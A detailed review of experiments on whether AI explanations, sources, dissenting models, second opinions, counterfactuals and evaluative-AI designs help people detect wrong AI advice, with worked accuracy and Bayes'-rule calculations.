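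Whether people can make that check depends on the question as well as the form of explanation. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so, the user can verify the answer from the highlight alone. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the user has to read the whole review to find out that the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. Even a path drawn through a maze proves only that an exit can be reached. To show that it is the nearest exit, the AI would have to draw the shortest path to every exit.

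Fok and Weld describe two ways unverifiable explanations can fail. The AI may give a credible reason for a wrong answer, as with the film review. Or it may give a bad reason for a right answer, so the user either rejects the answer or has to solve the problem from scratch. For some questions, nobody can verify the answer in advance. For example, one of two borrowers with identical applications may repay a loan while the other defaults.

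Even a poor AI can be useful if people can verify its answers. In one example, an AI picks the right label for an image only 10% of the time, but its users can always tell when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept the correct answers and label the other images unaided, reaching an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Bayes' rule extends the argument to explanations that users can only partly check:

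odds that the answer is right, given the explanation = odds beforehand × P(explanation | right answer) / P(explanation | wrong answer)

Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time on a two-option task, and a user accepts its answer when the explanation is convincing and picks the other option when it isn't. If 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones come with a convincing explanation, the user is right in 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 70% = 85% of cases, which is better than the AI's 75%. If 90% of wrong answers also come with a convincing explanation, the user is right in 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% of cases, which is worse than the AI alone. Convincing explanations are then equally common for right and wrong answers, so the user can't use them to tell which answers are right. If the explanations were fully verifiable, no wrong answer would pass the user's check.

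Fok and Weld compared their argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public. A stronger test would have independent judges rate the explanations before anyone ran the experiment.

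### An early test with equally good people and AI

Two of those three exceptions come from a much-cited set of experiments by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Earlier studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. The team pointed out that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people judging the nutritional content of food were right 46% of the time alone and 74% with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. Anything that made people accept more advice would have looked like a success. (One study on this list, a quiz game, is apparently the same one that Fok and Weld, who both worked on this paper, later counted among their five successes.)

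Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Participants who had AI help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases. For the LSAT, one of the researchers shortened a prep book's explanation of each right answer and wrote a supporting argument in the same style for each wrong one. Participants could therefore see a competent argument for the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

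On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the answer. None of the explanations clearly improved accuracy over showing only the answer and confidence in any task. In the beer and LSAT tasks, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Highlights a researcher picked by hand did no better than automatic ones, so poor highlighting was probably not the reason explanations didn't help more.

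The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer explained were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. The team suggests that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to discount its advice. Participants could learn this because they found out after each review whether they had been right.

### Rationales written by language models

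Highlighted words can be hard to interpret, and a clear paragraph might do better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations with 320 people. Participants predicted whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned above a threshold. They saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, either alone or with a rationale that the researchers had asked it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The model was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

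The rationales had no detectable effect on accuracy, but they did affect how often people followed the AI. The neutral style increased reliance most clearly, while the extremely persuasive style, which used exaggerated language, increased it less. The researchers had expected accuracy to fall with each increase in persuasiveness, but it did not. In a later exploratory analysis, they found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why following a mostly accurate AI more often did not improve accuracy.

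*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gives separate figures for right and wrong answers. In the experiment, 308 participants each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from an invented assistant called Theta. Theta was right on half of the questions, and participants received no feedback. Each of its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The researchers produced explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct.

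The last column applies the accuracy formula from the first section to their acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only an explanation, they accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Without sources, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, whether or not they saw an explanation. This is partly because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers looked more likely from the start.

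Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. When they saw an explanation without sources, they gave right answers an average of 5.52 and wrong ones 5.51. ChatGPT had argued about equally well for both, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule was close to 1, and a good justification was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

Visible chain-of-thought reasoning could have the same weakness, since a model can write fluent steps towards a wrong answer. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. The reasoning and verdict appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

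### How accuracy rises without better error detection

Explanations improve accuracy in some experiments, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they helped people catch the AI's mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, reported enough detail to show why. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in 16 real listings were reasonable or too high. Three independent car experts supplied the right answers. An AI based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged each listing from its photographs and specifications, and the researchers selected listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75%. Half of the participants also saw a short written explanation.

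People with explanations accepted 74.6% of right advice, compared with 69.9% without, a statistically significant increase. They overrode 37.7% of wrong advice, compared with 40.0% without, which was not a significant change. In the terms of this reference, overreliance was 60.0% without explanations and 62.3% with them. The formula turns these rates into accuracy:

without explanations: 0.75 × 69.9% + 0.25 × 40.0% = 62.4%

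with explanations: 0.75 × 74.6% + 0.25 × 37.7% = 65.4%

The table shows the same result per 100 decisions.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 75) | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| Right advice rejected (of 75) | 22.6 | 19.0 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | 15.0 | 15.6 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| Right final decisions (of 100) | 62.4 | 65.4 |

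Accuracy rose by three percentage points. Accepting more of the right advice added about 3.5 points, and rejecting less of the wrong advice took away about 0.6. People caught no more of the AI's errors, and may have caught slightly fewer. The discrimination measure d′ was about 0.3 in both groups, so neither was good at telling right advice from wrong. Both groups would have done better by accepting all the advice, which would have made them 75% accurate.

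The change in error detection is uncertain because only a quarter of the decisions involved wrong advice. The confidence interval is wide enough that the override rate could have fallen to roughly 32% or risen to roughly 44%. Explanations may therefore have helped people a little with errors, or done more harm than the averages suggest. The overall gain in accuracy was also only just significant, on a preregistered one-sided test.

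Mishra and colleagues also tested a second kind of transparency, in which some participants saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, as well as its overall verdict. This raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but reduced overriding of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Overall accuracy rose by an estimated two points or so, a gain too small to confirm in this experiment. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

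This extra information changed decisions only when the two assessments agreed. People then accepted 75.0% of wrong advice, up from 62.5% when they couldn't see the agreement. Agreement didn't make the verdict more likely to be correct, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its assessments agreed or not. Participants apparently took the assessments for two independent opinions, although both came from the same model.

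The explanations in this experiment described features that participants could already see in the listing. They did not include the sale prices of similar cars, which would have given participants something to compare the price with.

In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) found that explanations often made people more accurate in a game and a simulated radiology task, but did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. An accuracy gain alone is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps people supervise an AI.

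### Sources and evidence

Sources had a different effect from explanations in the experiment with Theta. Adding only sources to an answer raised acceptance of right answers by about six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten. People became better at telling the two apart, though they were still poor at it.

The sources contained information independent of Theta's answer. Kim and colleagues supplied real, relevant and mostly accurate sources, so they tended to support right answers and contradict wrong ones. Links to invented or irrelevant pages would not do this, and could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

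Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none and 19.5% for those who had no sources. Participants chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Even in that group, nearly two-thirds of the final answers agreed with Theta's wrong one.

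Adding an explanation to the sources undid much of their benefit, raising the share of wrong answers people accepted from 68.2% to 76.9%. Whether a designer should leave the explanation out depends on how accurate the AI is. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, sources alone would give the highest accuracy when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, sources with an explanation would do better, because the extra right answers people accepted would outnumber the extra wrong ones. A designer who cares mainly about catching errors might still prefer sources alone.

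*Show me the evidence*, by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), made evidence easier to reach by putting two documents inside the interface of an AI fact-checker, where participants could open them with a click. The 208 participants judged eight claims, and the AI was right on half. One group saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, another an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third only the verdict and a certainty score. For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

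| Group | Right predictions used | Wrong predictions used |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Uncertainty explained | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups were not significant, and d′ was about 1.0 in all three. Explanations neither helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones nor clearly increased overreliance.

People used wrong predictions much less often here than they accepted Theta's wrong answers. All three groups had the evidence, so the experiment did not test whether the evidence made the difference. Participants could also reject a prediction by asking for more research, without committing to the opposite answer, and the questions and the AI were different too.

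The experiment shows that people will look at evidence when it is easy to reach, since 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The share was 83% in the group without explanations and 55% to 57% in the groups with them, so the explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation often gave people enough information to decide. The reduced checking did not lead to clearly worse decisions in this experiment, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised the documents and people could compare the two.

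### Faults that users can see

Some explanations reduce overreliance because they contain a visible fault. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the question about Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, put Brazil's share at roughly half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

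The researchers hadn't planted these contradictions, and they occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in ways that also affected acceptance. The effect also looks smaller when compared with giving no explanation. People accepted 73.2% of wrong answers that came without one, averaged over answers with and without sources, and about seven in ten still accepted an answer when the figures in front of them refuted it. The contradictions seem mostly to have cancelled the extra persuasion that an explanation brings.

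Showing people similar examples can also expose an AI's weak spots. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people either predict incomes from census data or guess professions from online biographies. Participants first worked alone, then repeated the cases with an AI that was right on 62.5% of them. For half the cases, the explanation showed how much each feature or word contributed to the AI's prediction. For the other half, it showed the two most similar training cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

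With the feature explanations, people were right 60.6% of the time about incomes and 64.4% about professions, little different from the 61.1% and 60.0% they scored alone. With similar examples, they scored 71.1% and 71.2%, better than either they or the AI did alone. When the AI was wrong, feature explanations made people less accurate than they were without help, while examples left their accuracy about the same.

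The detailed results suggest a reason. The table combines both tasks and counts only the decisions that people made with similar examples.

| AI's predictions for the two similar cases | Decisions where the AI was right | Decisions where the AI was wrong | Of these, person answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 93 | 33 | 9 |
| One right, one wrong | 37 | 22 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 23 | 20 |

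When the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, it was also always wrong about the new one, and people nearly always noticed the error. In the remaining cases where the AI was wrong, people answered correctly only 14 times out of 55. Consistent with this, many participants commented as they worked that they distrusted a prediction after seeing that the AI had misjudged both similar cases.

The study was small, and its participants were mostly highly educated people with experience of machine learning, who may be quicker than others to read a failed prediction as a warning. It also had no group that saw the AI's predictions without an explanation. A program could check for errors on similar cases and turn the result into a confidence score, so the benefit may not depend on showing people the examples.

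Accurate sources, self-contradictions and failed predictions on similar cases each gave people a sign that appeared more often with wrong answers than with right ones, and that they could recognise without already knowing the answer. None of the 12 explanations for Theta's right answers contradicted itself, and the AI never misjudged both similar cases when it was right about the new one. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule was far from 1 for each of these signs. Agreement between the car-pricing assessments was just as easy to see and also changed people's decisions, but its ratio was exactly 1, meaning it was as common with wrong answers as with right ones.

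This supports a milder version of the argument from verification. Fok and Weld themselves treat verification as a matter of degree. An explanation has to contain something that depends on whether the answer is right, even if it doesn't prove the answer. Ordinary highlights and fluent rationales often contain nothing like that, because software can generate them equally well for a wrong answer.

Visible faults in explanations are also an unreliable safeguard. Nine of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers contained no contradiction. A better model might contradict itself less but still make mistakes, which would leave users with less warning of them.

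People also have to read an explanation to find the fault in it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) studied 283 people who predicted whether students would drop out of university, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. As an attention check, the researchers hid an instruction in some explanations telling people to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown this instruction, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

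The hidden instruction appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read on. They generally spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own answer as when it didn't. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on people noticing faults in the text, because people who have made the same mistake as the AI most need to notice them.

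## Experiments that show an opposing explanation

People who have made the same mistake as an AI have little reason to search its explanation for faults. An interface can give them a reason by presenting a case for the other answer. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested this idea with hotel reviews. They compare a person who sees only an ordinary AI explanation to a judge who hears only one side's lawyer and may give that side's case too much weight. They propose adding an explanation from a second model that predicts the opposite. The comparison is loose because, unlike AI systems in multi-turn debates, neither model responds to the other's case.

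### When two models disagree

Suppose models f and g are trained on the same data, and e(x, f) explains f's prediction for a case x. When the models' predictions differ (f(x) ≠ g(x)), g's explanation e(x, g) counts as dissenting from f's. The definition allows any kind of explanation and sets no minimum accuracy for g.

Dissent is therefore available only for cases on which the models disagree. If δ is the share of such cases and err is a model's error rate, then

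δ(f, g) ≤ err(f) + err(g)

The two models in the experiment were 87% and 79% accurate, and they disagreed on 32 of the 320 test reviews (10%). In a two-option task, models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so these two would have disagreed on 13% + 21% = 34% of reviews if they had never made the same mistake. Most of their mistakes must therefore have been shared, and users get no warning when both models make the same mistake.

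The accuracy figures may come from a different set of reviews. If one model was eight points more accurate and the two disagreed on 32 reviews, the weaker model was right on only about three of the 32, but the experiment used eight reviews where it was right.

### The hotel-review experiment

Reingold and colleagues asked participants to judge whether 20 reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and the fakes from paid writers who had seen only a hotel's name and website. The researchers wanted a task that software does better than people and in which explanations don't prove the answer, so they ruled out mazes, where a drawn path shows that the solution is correct.

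All 20 reviews came from the set on which the models disagreed. The more accurate model, which the researchers call the reference model, was wrong on eight of them. This made it 60% accurate, about as good as people are without help. Every participant saw its predictions, and the 178 participants were in four groups of about 45:

- One group saw only the prediction.
- The single-explanation group also saw highlighted words that supported the prediction.
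- The dissent group saw the same highlights, then a line saying that another model predicted the opposite, with that model's supporting words.
- The for-and-against group saw the reference model's evidence on both sides, with words suggesting a genuine review in one colour and words suggesting a fake in another.

Overreliance was lower in the dissent group than in the single-explanation group (p < 0.001) and the for-and-against group (p = 0.009). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The dissent group reported the least trust in the AI. The researchers also expected a single explanation to cause more overreliance than a prediction alone, but they don't report that it did.

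Members of the for-and-against group also had two sets of highlights to read, so extra reading alone can't explain the effect of dissent. But because no group saw the second model's prediction without its highlights, the experiment can't show whether the opposing explanation contributed to the effect or whether learning that another model disagreed was enough.

### What happened to right advice

Overall accuracy would not necessarily have dropped if dissent had merely made people reject right predictions as well, though Reingold and colleagues argue that it would have. With 12 right predictions and eight wrong ones, a 15-point fall in overreliance gives each person 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 more correct answers. A 10-point fall in acceptance of right advice takes away 12 × 0.10 = 1.2, so accuracy stays the same.

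If overreliance had fallen by 15 points and nothing else had changed, accuracy would have risen by six points. Accuracy did not change, as we would expect if people had become warier of all the predictions. But with about 45 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points.

The paper shows the group averages only in a chart, but its supplement contains enough to estimate them. Another 45 people judged the reviews without AI and were 61% accurate. The supplement also gives Cohen's κ, which measures how much people's answers agree with the model's beyond chance. κ was 0.115 for people without AI and 0.34 for the single-explanation group. The dissent group's agreement was similar to that of people without AI.

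If the model called about half of the reviews genuine, chance agreement is 50% and total agreement is 50% + κ/2. The estimates below also assume that every group was 61% accurate.

| Agreement with the model | No AI | Single explanation | With dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 56% | 67% | about 56% |
| Right predictions | 64% | 73% | about 64% |
| Wrong predictions | 43% | 58% | about 43% |

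The estimated changes are close to the illustrative falls of 15 and 10 points. Dissent seems to have cancelled the AI's influence, so that people decided much as they would have without the AI. The supplement supports this reading, because the dissent group's answers differed significantly from those of people without AI on only one of the 20 reviews. Cancelling the AI's influence is an improvement if the AI was misleading people, but a designer could get the same result by removing the AI.

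Dissent would have a worse effect on people's accuracy if the model were more accurate. If dissent always reduced overreliance by 15 points and acceptance of right advice by 10, people's accuracy would change by 15(1 − p) − 10p points, where p is the share of the model's predictions that are right. The change would be zero when p is 60%, a loss of 3.75 points at 75%, and a loss of 6.75 points at 87%, the reference model's usual accuracy.

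In practice the loss would be smaller, because dissent appears only where the models disagree, and the reference model is less reliable there. The size of the loss depends on how often the reference model is right in those cases, which depends on how the designer obtains the second model.

### Making models disagree

Reingold and colleagues tried two ways of training a second model to disagree more often overall. One penalises the second model, g, for matching the reference model, f. Its training minimises

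average error of g against the true answers + λ × average error of g against the opposite of f's predictions

where a larger λ produces more disagreement. The other method gives extra weight to training examples that the reference model gets wrong, multiplying each one's weight by 1 + λ.

The paper reports how often the models disagreed and what share of the reference model's 38 errors the second model corrected. The last two columns convert these figures to counts out of 320 reviews.

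| Second model | Its accuracy | Disputes a wrong prediction | Disputes a right prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty method, λ = 0 | 88.9% | 15 | 12 |
| Penalty method, λ = 0.5 | 80.7% | 14 | 40 |
| Weighting method, λ = 0 | 85.9% | 11 | 17 |
| Weighting method, λ = 50 | 82.6% | 15 | 32 |

The λ = 0 rows show ordinary networks, trained in slightly different ways without the penalty that pushes them to disagree. The penalty produced many more disputes, but almost all of the extra ones were over correct predictions. Extra weighting did a little better, adding about four useful disputes and 15 misleading ones. On a second dataset, of incomes in Hawaii, the penalty raised the share of errors that the second model corrected from 13.5% to 43.6%, but the model's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 70.6%.

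With the ordinary network, the most useful in the table, the reference model was right on about 45% of disputed reviews. If people's agreement with the reference model fell by 15 points where it was wrong and 10 points where it was right, their accuracy on those reviews would rise by nearly four points. But the models disagreed on only 9% of reviews, so overall accuracy would rise by about 0.3 points. With the strongest penalty, it would fall by about 0.6 points. Even with the ordinary network, 23 of the 38 wrong predictions would appear without a dissent.

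The researchers also produced dissent on a single chosen case. They added the case to the training data with the opposite label and reduced the rest of the data, which gave that case more influence. With 1,280 training reviews, a linear model's prediction for the case changed 54% of the time, and the model remained 88.0% accurate on the test set. With 320 reviews, the prediction changed 91% of the time and accuracy was 84.4%. With 80 reviews, the prediction always changed, but accuracy fell to 67.5%.

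Alternatively, they took a trained neural network and kept training it on the chosen case until its prediction flipped. About 78% of cases flipped within 20 steps, and accuracy stayed between 88% and 90%.

These methods can produce an opposing model for nearly any prediction, right or wrong, so the existence of one is no evidence of an error. The number of steps needed to flip a prediction might be evidence, but the paper doesn't report whether wrong predictions flipped sooner. The opposing model's explanation may also add little, because when a network flipped within five steps, its most influential words overlapped with the original model's by about 95%. Dissent of this kind is close to showing one model's evidence for and against a prediction, an approach that reduced overreliance less in the experiment.

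### Second opinions without an argument

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested an opposing answer without an explanation. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15. In the first experiment, which had 428 participants, some also saw the answer of another person who had judged the review without AI. The researchers chose these people so that their answers matched the AI's about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time.

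Second opinions reduced overreliance and increased under-reliance in all three groups. With the peers who agreed most, overreliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.1. According to the formula, these changes would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points, but the researchers detected no significant change in accuracy. They point out that second opinions are more likely to reduce accuracy as the AI improves.

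The peers who agreed most with the AI disputed 40% of its wrong answers and 18% of its right ones, so the answers they disputed were more likely than the others to be wrong. But the AI gave three times as many right answers as wrong ones, so even the answers these peers disputed were right 57% of the time. Participants would have done better to stay with the AI in those cases.

The peers who agreed least were right on about 42% of the reviews, worse than guessing, and they disputed right and wrong answers almost equally often. Participants relied on the AI less after a disagreement with either kind of peer. Agreement did not make them rely on it more, though it did in Mishra and colleagues' car-pricing experiment.

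In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the same opinions came from another AI model. The label had no detectable effect on reliance. In two of the four groups with second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than without them. Disagreement alone is evidently enough to reduce overreliance, which suggests that the second model's prediction may have accounted for much of the effect in the hotel-review experiment too.

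### Arguments for both sides from one language model

A language model can write an argument for any answer, so it can argue both sides of a question. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge claims written to be hard to check against Wikipedia. There were five groups of 16 people, and each person judged 20 claims. One group saw ChatGPT's verdicts, which were right 78% of the time, with explanations. Another saw contrastive explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false, without a verdict. A third saw only passages from Wikipedia.

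| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Contrastive explanations, which argue both sides, greatly reduced overreliance, but people also misjudged many more of the claims that ChatGPT got right. When the columns are weighted by ChatGPT's accuracy, people judged about 69% of claims correctly with both arguments, compared with 74% with a verdict and explanation. They judged 73% correctly with Wikipedia passages, but took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute with ChatGPT's explanation.

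People who saw both arguments mostly chose the stronger one, but ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. One such claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third of all time with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT repeated that ranking when arguing for the claim and correctly stated that he ranked fifth when arguing against it. Readers could see which fact was in dispute but had nothing to check it against. In other cases ChatGPT gave the same answer on both sides despite its instructions, and people sensibly inferred from this that the other answer was hard to defend.

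The next table compares three designs that add a second view to every case, although the peers in the second row usually agreed with the AI. Each pair of figures shows the result without the second view, then with it. d′ measures discrimination, and a higher c means people were less ready to accept advice.

| Design | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy of AI at which gains and losses cancel |
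|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenting explanations (Reingold and colleagues) | 58%, 43% | 73%, 64% | 0.43, 0.52 | −0.41, −0.10 | 60% |
| Second opinions (Lu and colleagues) | 79%, 67% | 87%, 81% | 0.33, 0.44 | −0.98, −0.67 | 66% |
| Arguments for both sides (Si and colleagues) | 65%, 44% | 87%, 73% | 0.74, 0.76 | −0.76, −0.23 | 60% |

The first row uses the estimates from κ, and the second starts from the acceptance rates of a typical participant in Lu and colleagues' regression model, so these figures are rough. In the third row, "accepted" means giving the same answer as ChatGPT's hidden verdict. In all three designs, people became noticeably less willing to accept advice but only slightly better, if at all, at telling right advice from wrong. By comparison, people given Wikipedia passages in Si and colleagues' experiment had a d′ of about 0.9.

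### Showing the opposing view only sometimes

An opposing view lowers accuracy mainly when the AI is right, so showing it at better-chosen moments might help. In their third experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues let participants request a second opinion, but most never did. Across everyone who had the option, under-reliance still rose, and overreliance did not fall significantly.

Lu and colleagues found that the 31 people who asked at least once for an opinion from the peers who agreed most with the AI did better than similar participants who did not have that option. Overreliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% in the comparison group, and accuracy was 73% and 69%, respectively. These figures imply that both groups accepted about 80% of the AI's correct advice, so d′ was roughly 0.9 for those who asked and 0.5 for the comparison group.

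This is the clearest sign in the second-opinion experiments that people got better at telling right AI advice from wrong, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of a few people who chose to ask for an opinion. They asked only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51%) than when it was right (47%). People who asked at least once for the opinions of the peers who agreed least with the AI also became warier of its advice when it was right.

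An interface can also show an opposing explanation only when the user's trust in the AI is high. *Adjust for Trust* tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing written cases. After each question or case, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors initially disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time if it was lower. Some participants saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, only when their trust was above 8. Others saw one every time.

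In high-trust cases, the timed counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%, depending on the task and the AI. The sum of overreliance and under-reliance fell by up to 36%. That is more than the largest drop in overreliance, so in at least one setting people must also have rejected correct advice less often, which general suspicion of the AI can't explain. Constant counter-explanations helped less, and where the AI was overconfident, high-trust users performed worse with them than with no counter-explanations.

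The groups had only 20 or 30 people each, and the method required people to rate their trust after every decision. The researchers could not predict moments of high trust well from people's behaviour alone. A product would have to keep asking for ratings or find a better way to estimate trust.

### Explaining what would change the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes how a case would have to differ for the AI to give another answer. It presents an alternative to the AI's output, but not as the right answer. *Understanding the effect of counterfactual explanations on trust* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested such explanations with seven therapists and ten laypeople, who assessed videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth. One explanation showed how far two measures of shoulder and elbow movement would have to fall for the AI to change its score from full to limited range of motion.

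Participants assessed eight cases in which they saw the features that mattered most to the AI's output, and eight in which they also saw counterfactuals. The AI was wrong on five of the eight cases in each set. The table shows how many fewer AI outputs people accepted when they saw counterfactuals.

| | Fewer wrong outputs accepted | Fewer right outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 (31%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
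| Laypeople | 28 of 50 (56%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The therapists apparently became equally sceptical of right and wrong outputs. The laypeople seem to have become much better at telling them apart, but other results cast doubt on this. Participants had first assessed each video without the AI. On the cases that the AI got wrong, seeing its output lowered laypeople's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 18.0 points with features alone and 14.0 with counterfactuals. A difference of four points can't account for 28 more correct decisions out of 50. Laypeople had probably already done better on the counterfactual cases before they saw the AI's output.

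The 21% reduction in overreliance reported in the paper's summary is the net increase in correct decisions with counterfactuals (29 of 136). That figure also depends on how often the AI was right, and would be much less favourable with an AI that was right in most cases. Counterfactuals also reduced average trust in the system from 74 to 45 out of 100 and added 18 seconds to each decision.

Counterfactuals don't always make people warier of AI. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactuals that gave ranges of values increased reliance compared with no explanation, while those that gave single values had no significant effect. The increase disappeared when the researchers hid key features of the case. Greater reliance doesn't by itself show that people relied on correct advice.

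### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) goes further and proposes that AI systems stop recommending an answer, an approach it calls evaluative AI. A diagnostic system might list diseases A and C as the most likely, let the doctor choose which to examine, and show evidence for and against each. The idea draws on research suggesting that people narrow down their options intuitively and then look for points for and against those that remain.

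Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for decisions at scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Evaluative AI therefore seems better suited to experts who have time to weigh the options and are accountable for the result.

Several systems apply the idea using weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows evidence for and against each possible diagnosis of a skin image. Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, built a model that infers what someone is trying to do and explains why one goal is likely and another is not. They report that people made better decisions about illegal fishing with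 it than with the alternatives they tested.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less favourable test with 375 people in Germany. Participants saw 20 characteristics of a person, such as age and education, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. Each participant made four estimates and could earn up to £6 on top of a £3 payment. The people they assessed came from a pool of 20, and the AI was right about 15 of them.

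The study scored estimates with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the income was above the median and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| Shown to participants | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI's probability only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
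| AI's probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative AI group scored worst, though the differences were not significant. Kornowicz chose the sample size to give a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so the experiment could have missed a smaller one in either direction. About 63% of the evaluative AI group opened evidence in every round. When participants described how they had decided, this group mentioned an average of 1.6 of the person's characteristics, compared with 3.1 in the group without AI. The evaluative AI group may have let the AI do some of the weighing that, under the proposal, people should do themselves.

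Kornowicz also describes an experiment by Le and colleagues (2024) that favoured the approach. Participants sorted houses into three price bands using six features. They made better decisions with evidence for each option, and took no longer. The interface displayed some evidence from the start, whereas Kornowicz's participants had to click to see any.

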